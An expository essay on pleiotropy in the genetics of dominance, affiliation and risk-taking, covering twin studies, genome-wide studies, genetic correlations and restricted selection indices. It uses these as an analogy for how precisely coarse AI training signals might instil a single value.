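# Pleiotropy in the genetics of social behaviour and the precision with which training signals can instil values

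## The question and the genetics behind it

Pleiotropy is the influence of one genetic variant on two or more traits. According to *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits*, the German scientist Ludwig Plate coined the word more than a hundred years ago to describe a unit of heredity that affects several traits. In social behaviour, for example, a variant that makes its carriers slightly more sociable might also make them slightly more willing to take risks. Geneticists have long studied how often this happens. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have also turned to genes.

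Developers train AI systems with coarse signals, which shape a learning system without specifying the value it should acquire. Rewards and gene variants are both coarse signals. The question is whether such a signal can instil one value and leave everything else unchanged, or whether it always changes several traits together.

Genes look like a useful precedent for AI training because they influence values under a similar constraint. A child learns what friendship, rank and embarrassment are only after birth, long after the genome is fixed, yet nearly every adult cares about them. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) compares the genome's position to that of people training an AI, and argues that genes cannot directly access concepts the brain has yet to learn. The essay belongs to shard theory, an account of human values that Alex Turner developed with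 Quintin Pope and that *The heritability of human values* criticises using behaviour genetics. One commenter on that critique noted that humans have about 25,000 genes and some 100 trillion synapses. The commenter roughly estimated that the innate reward circuitry might therefore fill thousands of lines of pseudocode, while a full description of an adult's desires would take millions or billions. If genes do shape values through such limited circuitry, the traits that shift together when genes vary may indicate how precisely a coarse training signal can instil values.

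On the AI side, the learning system is a language model, a network with billions of numerical weights that first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust it through further training. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of text, and each step changes the weights slightly to make that text more probable. In reward training, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from preference labels. A rater marks the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. If the better answer was honest but also polite, long and confident, the label does not record which of those qualities led the rater to choose it. The update also changes weights that the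 model uses for many other purposes. For both reasons, training can cause spillover, which is any change in a trait that the signal was not meant to change.

### Variants, loci and heritability

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and most of it is the same in everyone. A variant is a difference at a particular place in the sequence. The most important type here is the single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, where one letter commonly varies between people. Because chromosomes come in pairs, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. A locus is a stretch of the genome that contains a variant associated with a trait. Geneticists usually call a variant common if the less frequent version makes up at least 1% of the copies in a population, and rare if it makes up less. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*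 (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold.

Personality is highly polygenic, which means that very many genetic variants contribute to it. *Personality Genomics*, a review of the field by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), puts their number at many thousands, each with an extremely small effect. No single gene determines extraversion in the way that one gene determines whether someone has cystic fibrosis.

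Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals within one population that is associated with genetic differences. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, the term dates from the 1930s, when breeders wanted to know how strongly milk yield or seed production would respond to selection. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 participants that estimated the heritability of human personality at about 40%.

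That figure means that about two fifths of the variance in a trait such as sociability within a population is associated with genetic differences between people. It does not mean that genes supply 40% of any one person's sociability. *From observational to dynamic genetics* makes the same point about height, which has a heritability of around 80%, although this doesn't mean that 80% of a person's height comes from their genes. The figure also depends on where and when the sample was taken, as Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) stress in *How to estimate heritability*. If every child grew up in identical conditions, environmental differences would shrink and heritability would rise, even if no genes changed.

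A trait can have low heritability even when genes matter a great deal to it. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* uses the example of fingers. Genes give nearly everyone five on each hand, so much of the variation in number comes from accidents with power tools and machines. Similarly, if every human genome built in the same wish for company, that wish would add nothing to heritability, which measures only how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. Studies of variants can show what happens when the genetic signal changes a little, but they reveal almost nothing about how the shared part of the genome produces a wish for company.

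### Kinds of pleiotropy

A variant can come to affect two traits by several routes, and they have different implications for whether anyone could separate the traits.

The simplest case is a gene that acts in several tissues. In *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) imagine a gene active only in developing bone, whose disruption reduces height and does little else. They contrast it with a gene for a transcription factor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes, that works throughout the body. Disrupting this second gene reduces height even more but also affects many other organs. But a variant need not disrupt the whole gene. Most variants found in association studies lie outside the protein-coding sequence, and some change a gene's activity only in one cell type or at one stage of development. A gene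 with many functions can therefore carry a variant with a nearly specific effect. This is encouraging for the question of precision, and it means that the number of functions a gene has is a poor guide to how widely a particular variant's effects spread.

Alternatively, one pathway may serve several behaviours. For example, a variant that altered how strongly the brain responds to reward might make its carriers seek out company more, push harder for status and gamble more, with none of the three behaviours causing the others. A signal that acts on the shared pathway will change all three.

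In mediated pleiotropy, a variant affects one trait, which then affects another. *HOPS*, a paper on scoring pleiotropy, gives the example that any variant that raises LDL cholesterol should also raise the risk of coronary artery disease, because the cholesterol contributes to the disease. Similarly, a variant that makes people more sociable might lead them to spend more evenings in bars and drink more. The variant would then be associated with drinking even if it didn't affect the brain's response to alcohol. In principle, a change of circumstances could break that link, since sociable people in a town without bars would not drink more, but it would not break a link caused by a shared pathway.

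*Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* uses "biological" or "horizontal" pleiotropy for direct effects on two or more traits, and "vertical" pleiotropy for an effect on one trait that is mediated by another. It also warns of spurious pleiotropy, where the overlap comes from misclassified diagnoses, study design, or two separate variants that sit close together on a chromosome and are usually inherited together. An association between one locus and two traits therefore doesn't show by itself which of these explains the overlap.

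### How twin studies and genome-wide studies work

A twin study needs no DNA measurements. Identical twins have the same genome at conception, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds normally grow up together. If identical pairs resemble each other more in some trait, the extra resemblance points to genes. *Worldwide Well-Being* sets out the standard arithmetic, known as Falconer's equations, where *r* is the correlation between the twins of a pair:

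- Heritability = 2 × (*r* identical − *r* fraternal)
- Shared environment = 2 × *r* fraternal − *r* identical
- Non-shared environment = 1 − *r* identical

The first line doubles the difference between the two correlations because moving from fraternal to identical pairs adds only half of the genetic effect. If a trait has a correlation of 0.45 in identical pairs and 0.25 in fraternal pairs, its heritability is 0.40. The shared environment, meaning whatever makes children of one home alike apart from their genes, accounts for 0.05. The remaining 0.55 covers chance, measurement error and experiences that differ between the twins.

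If the fraternal correlation were 0.15 instead, the estimate for the shared environment would be −0.15, which is impossible. Geneticists read such a result as a sign of non-additive effects, where variants matter in combination. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share far fewer than half. Personality data often show this pattern. However, *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* points out that two correlations are too few to estimate all the possible components, so researchers must assume that one or more of them is zero.

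They must also assume that the environment makes identical pairs no more alike than it makes fraternal pairs. If parents and friends treat identical twins more similarly in ways that affect the trait, the method attributes the added similarity to genes and overstates heritability. The method also assumes random mating. When similar people have children together, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, which lowers the estimate.

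In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, researchers test millions of common DNA variants one at a time to see whether the average score rises or falls with the number of copies a person carries. At the usual 5% level, a million independent tests would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers require a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Detecting tiny effects at that threshold takes very large samples. The threshold is strict partly because of earlier studies that picked a handful of genes with plausible biology, such as the serotonin transporter gene, and tested them in small groups. Schwaba and colleagues report that nearly all of those findings failed to replicate.

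A GWAS hit identifies a region of the genome more reliably than it identifies a cause, because neighbouring variants are often inherited together and any of them may be responsible. Differences in ancestry can also create misleading associations. If people in one region carry a variant more often and, for cultural reasons, also score higher on openness, the variant will appear to influence openness. Researchers reduce this problem by analysing people of similar ancestry and adding statistical controls. Comparing siblings works better, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies each child inherits, so genetic differences between siblings come close to a randomised experiment.

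The same data can be used to estimate heritability. One method measures how well genetic similarity predicts similar scores among thousands of unrelated people, some of whom happen to be slightly more alike genetically than others. Other methods use the summary results of a GWAS. Both approaches estimate SNP heritability, which mostly covers the additive effects of common variants. Researchers can also add up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects, into a polygenic index that predicts the trait in new samples. They can also compare GWASs of two traits to estimate their genetic correlation, which measures how far the genetic influences on the traits coincide, on a scale from −1 to 1.

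### Why the two methods give different figures

For personality, Schwaba and colleagues put heritability at about 30–60% in twin and family studies and at about 5–15% from common variants, with a median near 10%. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because many large cohorts use short questionnaires, sometimes a single question, and random error in the answers weakens any genetic association. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), a GWAS of up to 1.14 million people, found that common variants explained 4.8–9.3% of the variance in each trait overall, and 9.3–13.3% when the questionnaires had typical reliability.

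Rare variants account for some of the heritability that common variants miss. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated heritability from the whole-genome sequences of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British adults, and compared it with estimates from relatives in the same cohort. Across 34 traits, the sequences captured on average about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points coming from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and low mood, the heritability estimates were 0.185 from sequences and 0.212 from relatives, a difference well within the margin of error.

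So very little of the heritability of neuroticism seems to be missing if the benchmark is the estimate from ordinary relatives. Twin studies give much higher estimates. *The genetics of neuroticism* cites a meta-analysis in which personality was 47% heritable in twin studies and 22% heritable in family and adoption studies. The meta-analysis attributed the difference to non-additive genetic effects. This fits the figures, because identical twins share whole combinations of variants, while parents pass on single variants and mostly break up the combinations. But the same gap would appear if identical twins were treated more alike than fraternal twins, or if fraternal twins tended to describe themselves by contrast with each other. Twin correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

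A GWAS of personality captures perhaps a quarter of the heritability estimated from twin studies. When the two methods give different results about which traits go together, one possible reason is that they measure partly different genetic influences.

### Three motivations to test

Dominance, affiliation and risk-taking make good test cases because researchers have studied them in people and in other animals. Each is a social motivation, a lasting tendency to seek or avoid a kind of social outcome. Dominance is the pursuit of rank or influence over others, and affiliation is the pursuit of company and closeness. Risk-taking is the willingness to accept a possible loss, including loss of face.

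Human studies mostly measure these traits by questionnaire, and Schwaba and colleagues note that ratings by friends and family tend to give similar results. The usual framework is the Big Five, which sorts personality into extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Dominance generally appears as assertiveness, a narrower trait within extraversion, but the match is imperfect because a person can speak up readily without wanting to outrank anyone. Affiliation appears as sociability, also within extraversion, and in part as compassion and trust, which are part of agreeableness. UK Biobank has its own questions on sociability and loneliness. For risk-taking, it asks people whether they would describe themselves as someone who takes risks, which doesn't distinguish financial risks from social ones.

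Animal researchers watch behaviour instead: which of two animals gives way, how long one stays near another, whether it will cross an open space.

In human studies, a total score for extraversion combines assertiveness and sociability, so a genetic variant associated with that total might affect dominance, affiliation or both. Only studies that measure the narrower traits separately can show whether a variant affects one or both.

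## Define and measure a precise effect

Once a study scores assertiveness and sociability separately, it can measure how precise an effect on assertiveness is by how much sociability changes for each standard deviation increase in average assertiveness. The effect is precise if this ratio is close to zero for sociability and every other trait that matters. The same ratio works for a gene variant, a breeding programme and the fine-tuning of a language model. Animal breeders developed most of the mathematics because they had a practical need for it. Selecting hens that lay more eggs, for example, tends to produce smaller eggs.

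### The genetic correlation

The summed effects of all a person's variants on a trait are the person's breeding value for it. Breeding values differ between people, and their variance is the trait's additive genetic variance. If people with high breeding values for trait X also tend to have high ones for trait Y, the two sets of values have a positive covariance. The genetic correlation is this covariance in standardised form, where *A* stands for the breeding values:

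*r* = cov(*A*X, *A*Y) / √(var(*A*X) × var(*A*Y))

It differs from the ordinary correlation between people's scores, which also reflects any environmental influences that the traits share.

For variants that people inherit independently, the genetic covariance between traits X and Y is a sum over variants of the effect on X times the effect on Y, times a weight that is larger for more common variants. A variant that raises both traits adds to the sum, and one that raises X but lowers Y subtracts from it. A genetic correlation of zero can therefore arise because no variant affects both traits, or because thousands do and their contributions cancel.

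### The G matrix and the response to selection

With more than two traits, geneticists arrange the variances and covariances in a square table, the G matrix. The genetic variance of each trait runs down the diagonal, and the covariance of each pair fills the other cells. For two traits that both have a heritability of 0.40, measured in standard deviations, it looks like this:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
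| **X** | 0.40 | 0.40 × *r* |
| **Y** | 0.40 × *r* | 0.40 |

The matrix matters because it predicts what happens under selection. The multivariate breeder's equation, which Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, calls the Lande equation, is:

response = G × selection gradient

The response lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient has one number for each trait, which measures how strongly that trait affects reproductive success when the other traits stay the same. The equation makes simplifying assumptions, such as normally distributed traits, but it is the standard starting point.

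Suppose a breeder measures X in a large population and lets only the top 10% reproduce. In a normal distribution, the average of that top tenth lies 1.755 standard deviations above the population average, a figure that breeders call the selection intensity. The breeder ignores Y, so the selection gradient is 1.755 for X and 0 for Y. Multiplying it by the matrix gives:

- Change in X = 0.40 × 1.755 = 0.70 standard deviations
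- Change in Y = 0.40 × *r* × 1.755 = 0.70 × *r* standard deviations

Even without selection on Y, Y moves 0.13 standard deviations if the genetic correlation is 0.19 (a value from genome-wide data on human social traits) and 0.52 if the correlation is 0.74 (a value from a twin study).

A shift of 0.13 standard deviations is small, but it recurs every generation. If the G matrix stayed constant for ten generations, Y would move 1.3 standard deviations, which would put the new average above about 90% of the original population. In practice selection changes the matrix, so this is only a rough projection.

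The genetic correlation equals the ratio of the two changes only when the heritabilities are equal. Otherwise the ratio is *r* × √(heritability of Y / heritability of X). Spillover into a barely heritable trait can therefore be smaller than a high genetic correlation implies. For example, with a genetic correlation of 0.74 but a heritability of only 0.10 for Y, Y would move 0.26 standard deviations instead of 0.52.

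### What is left when Y must not move

A breeder who wants X to rise and Y to stay the same must select against Y just hard enough to cancel the change in Y caused by selection on X. In the example, that takes a selection gradient on Y of −*r* times the gradient on X. Because the covariance works in both directions, selecting against Y also reduces the response in X, to 1 − *r*² of what it would have been without selection on Y.

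*Evolvability and constraint in the evolution of three‐dimensional flower morphology* gives the general terms, which build on Hansen and Houle's *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters* (2008). Conditional evolvability is the predicted response in one direction when selection keeps certain other traits constant. Autonomy is the proportion of the genetic variance that remains available under that condition. When only one other trait is held constant, autonomy is 1 − *r*².

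Holding Y constant leaves 0.96 of the usable variation in X when the genetic correlation is 0.19, but only 0.45 when it is 0.74. The remaining fraction is 1 − r², so small correlations remove little of the variation, at least when there is only one trait to protect.

They add up, though. Suppose X has a genetic correlation of 0.19 with each of twenty side traits, and these traits are genetically uncorrelated with one another. Each takes away 0.19² = 0.036 of the genetic variance in X. Because these portions don't overlap, together they take away 0.72 and leave about 0.28. Twenty-eight such traits would take away more than all of the variance, so no population could have that many.

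Real side traits overlap, which makes them easier to protect together. If every pair of the twenty had a genetic correlation of 0.3, protecting them all would still leave 0.89 of the variance in X. The constraint depends on the number of independent directions in which the population must not move, and twenty items on a personality questionnaire may cover only a few. Any estimate also has sampling error. Brommer (2014), in *Using average autonomy to test whether behavioral syndromes constrain evolution*, points out that the average autonomy of a set of correlated behaviours doesn't show by itself whether they significantly constrain evolution, and proposes a test for this.

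### The restricted selection index

Breeders do this by ranking candidates on a selection index, a weighted sum of each animal's measurements. According to *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, Kempthorne and Nordskog's restricted index sets the expected genetic change in chosen traits to zero, and Mallard later generalised it to allow a specified nonzero change.

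In the two-trait example with a genetic correlation of 0.74, the restricted index is X − 0.74 × Y. An animal ranks highly if its X is high for its level of Y. If the ordinary correlation between the traits is also 0.74, keeping the top 10% on this index moves X by 0.47 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.70, and the expected change in Y is zero. If both correlations are 0.19, X still moves by 0.69 standard deviations.

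These losses are smaller than the autonomy figures might suggest, because autonomy compares responses to the same selection gradient on X. A breeder who keeps a fixed 10% of the animals selects harder on the variation that remains, so the response in X is multiplied by only the square root of the autonomy. In the case with twenty uncorrelated side traits, if ordinary and genetic correlations again match, X would move about 0.37 standard deviations per generation, or roughly half speed.

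Published comparisons show a wider range of losses from restricting selection. In *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection for the simultaneous improvement of two traits*, unrestricted indices produced 13.5% more gain in net merit than a restricted index when the traits were negatively correlated, and 112.2% more when they were positively correlated. The larger figure overstates the loss from precision, because net merit counted improvement in both traits, including the gains in the second trait that the restricted index was designed to prevent.

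*Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken* found that preventing change in some traits can either reduce or increase the gains in others. Under a dual-purpose breeding goal, holding five traits at zero change reduced the gains in production, feed intake and antibody response, but under one of the specialised goals, holding a single trait at zero change increased them. The increase is possible because an unrestricted index applies some selection pressure to every trait in the goal, and a restriction can free that pressure for the other traits.

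A more basic limitation is that the index protects only the traits that the breeder has measured, and only as well as the estimated G matrix allows. Side traits that nobody recorded can still change.

### How far pleiotropy spreads

The G matrix summarises the combined effects of a population's variants, but it doesn't show how many traits a typical variant affects. Geneticists have proposed three main answers.

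The oldest view is that every mutation affects every trait. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, proposed a geometric model in 1930 that implies this. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) describes an organism in this model as a point in a space with one dimension per trait, whose fitness depends on its distance from an optimal point. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction. A random direction almost always has some component along every axis, so every trait changes at least slightly.

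The more traits there are, the less likely a random mutation is to help. When the number of traits *n* is large, the chance that a mutation brings the organism closer to the optimum is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *s*√*n* / (2*d*), where *s* is the length of the mutation's step and *d* is the distance to the optimum. If *s* is one fifth of *d*, the chance is about 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400. In 2000 Orr used the model to calculate that a population's rate of adaptation falls steeply as the number of traits grows, an effect that became known as the cost of complexity.

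Under universal pleiotropy, no single variant would let a signal change one motivation alone. A variant that increased dominance would also alter affiliation, risk-taking and every other trait, and most of these side effects would be harmful if those traits were already near their optimum.

Zhang favours a modular view of pleiotropy, in which sets of genes affect sets of traits and most of the connections lie within a module. In a study of mice, 120 loci influenced 70 skeletal traits, and the median locus affected six. Across 558 human traits, variants significantly associated with at least one trait had a median of two associations, although the most pleiotropic variant had 79. Networks linking genes to the traits they affect in yeast, nematodes and mice were dozens of standard deviations more modular than randomly rewired versions.

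If this is right, a signal aimed at dominance would also change the traits that share a module with it, but leave other traits largely alone. It would then be important to know where the boundaries between modules lie. If assertiveness and sociability belonged to one module, a signal aimed at one would also change the other, even if the rest of the system were highly modular.

But the counts depend on what researchers can detect. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* shows that conclusions about restricted pleiotropy depend heavily on statistical choices such as the significance level. It also analyses models where every locus affects every trait by varying amounts. In such a model, a few effects would pass the significance threshold and the rest would look like zeros. This is a serious problem for the human figures, because a genome-wide study misses most of the tiny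 effects on any trait. Zhang accepts that limited statistical power could bias the counts downwards, but objects that universal pleiotropy is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always blame a missing effect on a small sample.

Precision depends more on the size of the side effects than on whether they are exactly zero. A variant that shifts affiliation by a thousandth of its effect on dominance is precise enough for almost any purpose. Zhang raises the possibility of measuring pleiotropy by the spread of a mutation's effects across many traits, which should depend less on the detection threshold than a count of affected traits does.

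The size of an effect still depends on circumstances. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* examined yeast mutants that had adapted to one laboratory condition. Only a few of the mutations' effects mattered to fitness in that condition, but testing the mutants in other conditions revealed distinct side effects that had been present all along without consequence. A test in the setting where selection took place can therefore make a change look much more specific than it is.

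Modularity also affects the cost of complexity, though researchers disagree about how much. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, concluded that modular pleiotropy weakens Orr's result only to a limited extent. Later measurements challenged Orr's assumption that a mutation's total effect stays the same however many traits it touches, so that its effect on each trait shrinks as the number of traits grows. Zhang cites data from yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis* in which mutations that touched more traits also had larger effects on each one. Under that pattern, populations adapt fastest at an intermediate level of pleiotropy. Pleiotropy therefore slows adaptation less than Orr's result implied, but the mutations that touch the most traits also have the largest side effects.

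*An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) used results from genome-wide studies to estimate that more than 100,000 variants have independent causal effects on height. The typical variant in the genome was associated with a difference of about 0.14 millimetres. Many of the relevant variants lie near genes that have no obvious connection with the trait. The paper's omnigenic model explains this by dividing genes into core genes, which affect a trait directly, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by altering the activity of core genes. Cells regulate their genes through dense networks, so almost any gene active in the right tissue is only a few steps away from a core gene. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, and their tiny effects add up to most of the heritability.

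Even narrow biochemical traits fit this pattern. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that blood urate level, which looks far simpler than any social motivation, is highly polygenic.

A variant can therefore affect several traits just because the same cells influence them all, which Boyle and colleagues call network pleiotropy. If this holds for social motivations, nearly every variant active in the relevant brain cells would slightly shift dominance, affiliation and risk-taking at once. A variant that shifted only one of them would be rare, as in Fisher's model, but the omnigenic model also explains when these shifts should align.

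### One variant and many variants together

Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, expressed the model in equations. A variant's effect on a trait is the sum, over the trait's core genes, of how much the variant changes each gene's activity multiplied by how much that activity changes the trait. If two traits have core genes in unrelated parts of the network, a variant may affect both, but the direction of one effect doesn't predict the direction of the other. The genetic correlation is then close to zero even though the traits share many variants. If the traits share core genes, or if the same regulators control the core genes of both, the directions can be consistently related, which produces a genetic correlation.

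Selection on a highly polygenic trait can be precise even if none of the variants it uses are. Suppose that every variant which raises X by one unit also shifts Y by one unit, up or down at random. Each variant is imprecise, because its side effect is as large as its main effect. If selection combines 100 of these variants, X rises by 100 units, while the shifts in Y mostly cancel and typically leave a change of about 10 units in either direction. With 10,000 variants, X rises by 10,000 units and Y typically changes by about 100, which is 1% as much.

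Cancellation removes only the random part of the side effects. If 59.5% of the variants pushed Y in the same direction as X and 40.5% pushed it the opposite way, the genetic correlation would be 0.19, and Y would change by about 19% as much as X. Using more variants would make this side effect more predictable but not smaller. A correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a split of 87% to 13%.

Even under universal pleiotropy, which seems the least favourable theory for precision, the genetic correlation between any two traits would be close to zero if many variants contributed and mutations moved organisms in random directions. Modularity is only one way to get precise responses. In *Genotype-Phenotype Maps Maximizing Evolvability*, Pavlicev and Hansen (2011) asked which arrangements let a trait respond most freely while others stay constant. The best ones combine high genetic variance with low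 covariance, and pleiotropic effects that cancel on average can provide this without any modules. Strict modularity can even slow the response, since it may leave fewer variants affecting each trait.

Breeding results and single-gene experiments measure different things. Selection on a polygenic trait slightly shifts the frequencies of thousands of variants, so their side effects can cancel. When an experiment disables one gene, no other variants offset its side effects, so it can cause broad changes even when the genetic correlations between the same traits are low. Conversely, a rare variant that acts in one cell type may have far more specific effects than selection on the whole trait.

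Cancellation also has limits, because each trait that must stay unchanged adds a condition that the combined variants must meet. Boyle and colleagues leave open whether pleiotropy restricts how many traits selection can change at once. A genetic correlation of zero between dominance and a total agreeableness score could also hide a rise in trust and an equal fall in compassion.

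## Compare twins: affiliation, dominance, risk and values

Twin studies can also estimate the genetic correlation between two traits. Researchers correlate one twin's score on trait X with the other twin's score on trait Y. If this cross-twin correlation is higher in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, the traits probably share some genetic influences. Falconer's equations then split the ordinary correlation between the traits just as they split the variance of a single trait.

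Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.30, and each has a heritability of 0.30 and no influence from the shared environment. If the cross-twin correlation is 0.22 in identical pairs and 0.11 in fraternal pairs, then:

- Genetic part = 2 × (0.22 − 0.11) = 0.22
- Shared-environment part = 2 × 0.11 − 0.22 = 0
- Non-shared part = 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08

The three parts add up to the observed 0.30. Researchers calculate the genetic correlation by dividing the genetic part by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities, which here gives 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73. The same step for the non-shared part, 0.08 / 0.70, gives an environmental correlation of 0.11. In this example, much the same genes influence both traits, but the experiences that differ between twins mostly affect only one of the two.

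Two traits can be weakly correlated even when their genetic correlation is strong. If each trait had a heritability of 0.10, a genetic correlation of 0.73 would add just 0.07 to the observed correlation. Genetic and environmental influences on the correlation can also cancel each other out.

When researchers study more than two traits, they fit one statistical model to all of them and drop the components that don't improve the fit. They can't tell from a genetic correlation in such a model which kind of pleiotropy produced it.

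### Closeness and hierarchy

*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two attitudes to hierarchy and two styles of close relationship. Some psychologists think harsh or cold parenting makes people both insecure in relationships and drawn to authority or group dominance. If they are right, the shared environment should account for much of the overlap among the four traits.

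The sample came from the Norwegian twin registry and included 708 complete same-sex pairs and 571 twins who took part without their co-twin, all aged 56 to 71. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others, and right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for a traditional society with strong authority. Anxiously attached people worry about being abandoned, while avoidantly attached people are uncomfortable with closeness. The twins also answered three questions about trust and five about altruistic acts.

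Heritability estimates for the six measures ranged from 0.22 to 0.32. Only authoritarianism showed a clear influence of the shared environment, at 0.30. The model that fitted best gave these genetic correlations:

| | Anxious attachment | Avoidant attachment | Authoritarianism | Social dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoidant attachment** | 0.62 | | | |
| **Authoritarianism** | 0.21 | 0.06 | | |
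| **Social dominance** | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.74 | |
| **Altruism** | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.35 |

The two hierarchy attitudes overlap heavily, and so do the two attachment styles, but the correlations between hierarchy and attachment are only 0.06 to 0.29. Under the breeder's equation, if selection raised social dominance orientation by one standard deviation, authoritarianism would rise by about 0.76, avoidant attachment by 0.25 and anxious attachment by 0.10. A genetic signal aimed at one of these traits would therefore strongly affect the other trait in its pair and affect the other pair much less.

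Kleppesto and colleagues suggest that humans evolved one system for intimate relationships and another for social hierarchy. The low correlations fit both that account and modular pleiotropy, but side effects that cancel out would also produce them. The result therefore supports specific responses to selection more firmly than it supports separate genes.

Trust correlated negatively with each of the four traits (−0.20 to −0.23), and the overlap was mainly genetic. A signal that made people more secure in relationships would therefore tend to raise trust, and so would one that made them less supportive of hierarchy, even though neither would have much effect on the other's target. Altruism had stronger genetic links to the hierarchy attitudes than to attachment.

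The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the heritability of anxious attachment ran from 0 to 0.44, and a genetic correlation is even less certain because it depends on two heritabilities and the overlap between them. The best-fitting model left out shared environmental effects on attachment, although separate analyses estimated them at 0.13 to 0.14, with intervals that included zero. If these effects are real, the model's genetic estimates include them, and some of the 0.62 correlation between the attachment styles may come from family life.

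The altruism scale had an internal consistency of only 0.42, partly because its items covered unrelated acts such as giving blood and pushing a stranger's car out of the snow. Such random error makes the genetic correlations for altruism less precise but doesn't bias them in a particular direction.

The dominance measure is a bigger problem for the question of social motivations. It includes the statement "Some groups of people must be kept in their place." Someone can agree with that without wanting to lead anyone, and an ambitious person can reject it. The study therefore shows that attitudes to group hierarchy are largely separate from attachment, but it leaves open whether wanting personal rank is separate from wanting company.

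### What parents and siblings add

A study of twins alone can't separate all the reasons family members resemble each other. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, therefore analysed 1,440 German twin families, with 1,198 complete twin pairs, 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. Including parents allowed the model to account for similarity between partners, and for parents passing on both genes and a home environment that reinforces their effects.

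Authoritarianism and social dominance orientation had similar total genetic variance, but the environment shaped them differently. In the model, authoritarianism showed direct parental influence and non-additive genetic effects. The match between parents' genes and the homes they provided accounted for about 17% of its variance after correction for measurement error. None of these three influences was significant for social dominance orientation. Experiences unique to each person explained 37% of its corrected variance, compared with 14% for authoritarianism. Two traits with much the same genetic influences can therefore respond to different experiences. Genetic correlations indicate how hard it is to separate traits through genes, but other influences may separate them more easily.

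In one analysis, Kandler and colleagues removed the correlation between the two attitudes from the scores. Identical twins still resembled each other more than fraternal twins on both attitudes, which suggests that each has some genetic influences of its own. This is consistent with the Norwegian genetic correlation of 0.74, which leaves 45% of the genetic variance in each trait independent of the other. Kandler and colleagues didn't estimate the genetic correlation themselves, so their study can't confirm that figure.

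An earlier German study that they describe is harder to reconcile with it. That study combined the twins' own answers with reports from people who knew them, which removes much of the bias in how people describe themselves. For authoritarianism, the corrected correlations were 0.88 in identical pairs and 0.60 in fraternal pairs. For social dominance orientation they were 0.66 and 0.62, which gives a heritability of 0.08 by Falconer's equations. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the twins' parents also resembled each other, which makes fraternal twins more alike. But if the heritability is really that low, genes explain little of the variation in social dominance orientation, and any genetic correlation with another trait would apply only to that small part.

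These estimates also depend on the equal-environments assumption. In the newer study, both attitudes showed an environmental influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings. For authoritarianism, this influence was negligible at age 15 and significant in the adult groups. One explanation is that twins talk about politics with each other and have the same friends. If identical twins do this more than fraternal twins, the assumption fails. Because a political conversation can shift both attitudes at once, this failure could inflate the genetic correlation between them as well as their heritabilities.

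### Values that resemble the three motivations

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts human values into ten types and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Three of the ten come close to dominance, affiliation and risk-taking. Power covers status and control over people, benevolence is concern for the welfare of people one is close to, and stimulation is the pursuit of excitement, including risk.

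Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, measured all ten in 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33. Heritability was 11% for power, 28% for benevolence and 19% for stimulation. The genetic correlations between the three, with 95% intervals, were:

- Power and benevolence: −0.18 (−0.59 to 0.18)
- Power and stimulation: 0.01 (−0.54 to 0.40)
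- Benevolence and stimulation: 0.20 (−0.36 to 0.57)

All three estimates are small, which is consistent with genes being able to shift each value separately, but the intervals are too wide to establish this. If the genetic correlation between benevolence and power were −0.59, holding benevolence constant would leave about 65% of the genetic variance in power available to selection, compared with 97% if the correlation were 0.18.

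Neighbouring values overlapped much more clearly. The genetic correlation was 0.77 between benevolence and universalism (concern for people in general and for nature) and 0.75 between tradition and conformity. It was 0.71 between power and achievement, but this figure deserves little weight because the same study estimated the heritability of achievement at zero. The correlation came from a second model that left out the shared environment, so family influences on both values could appear as genetic overlap.

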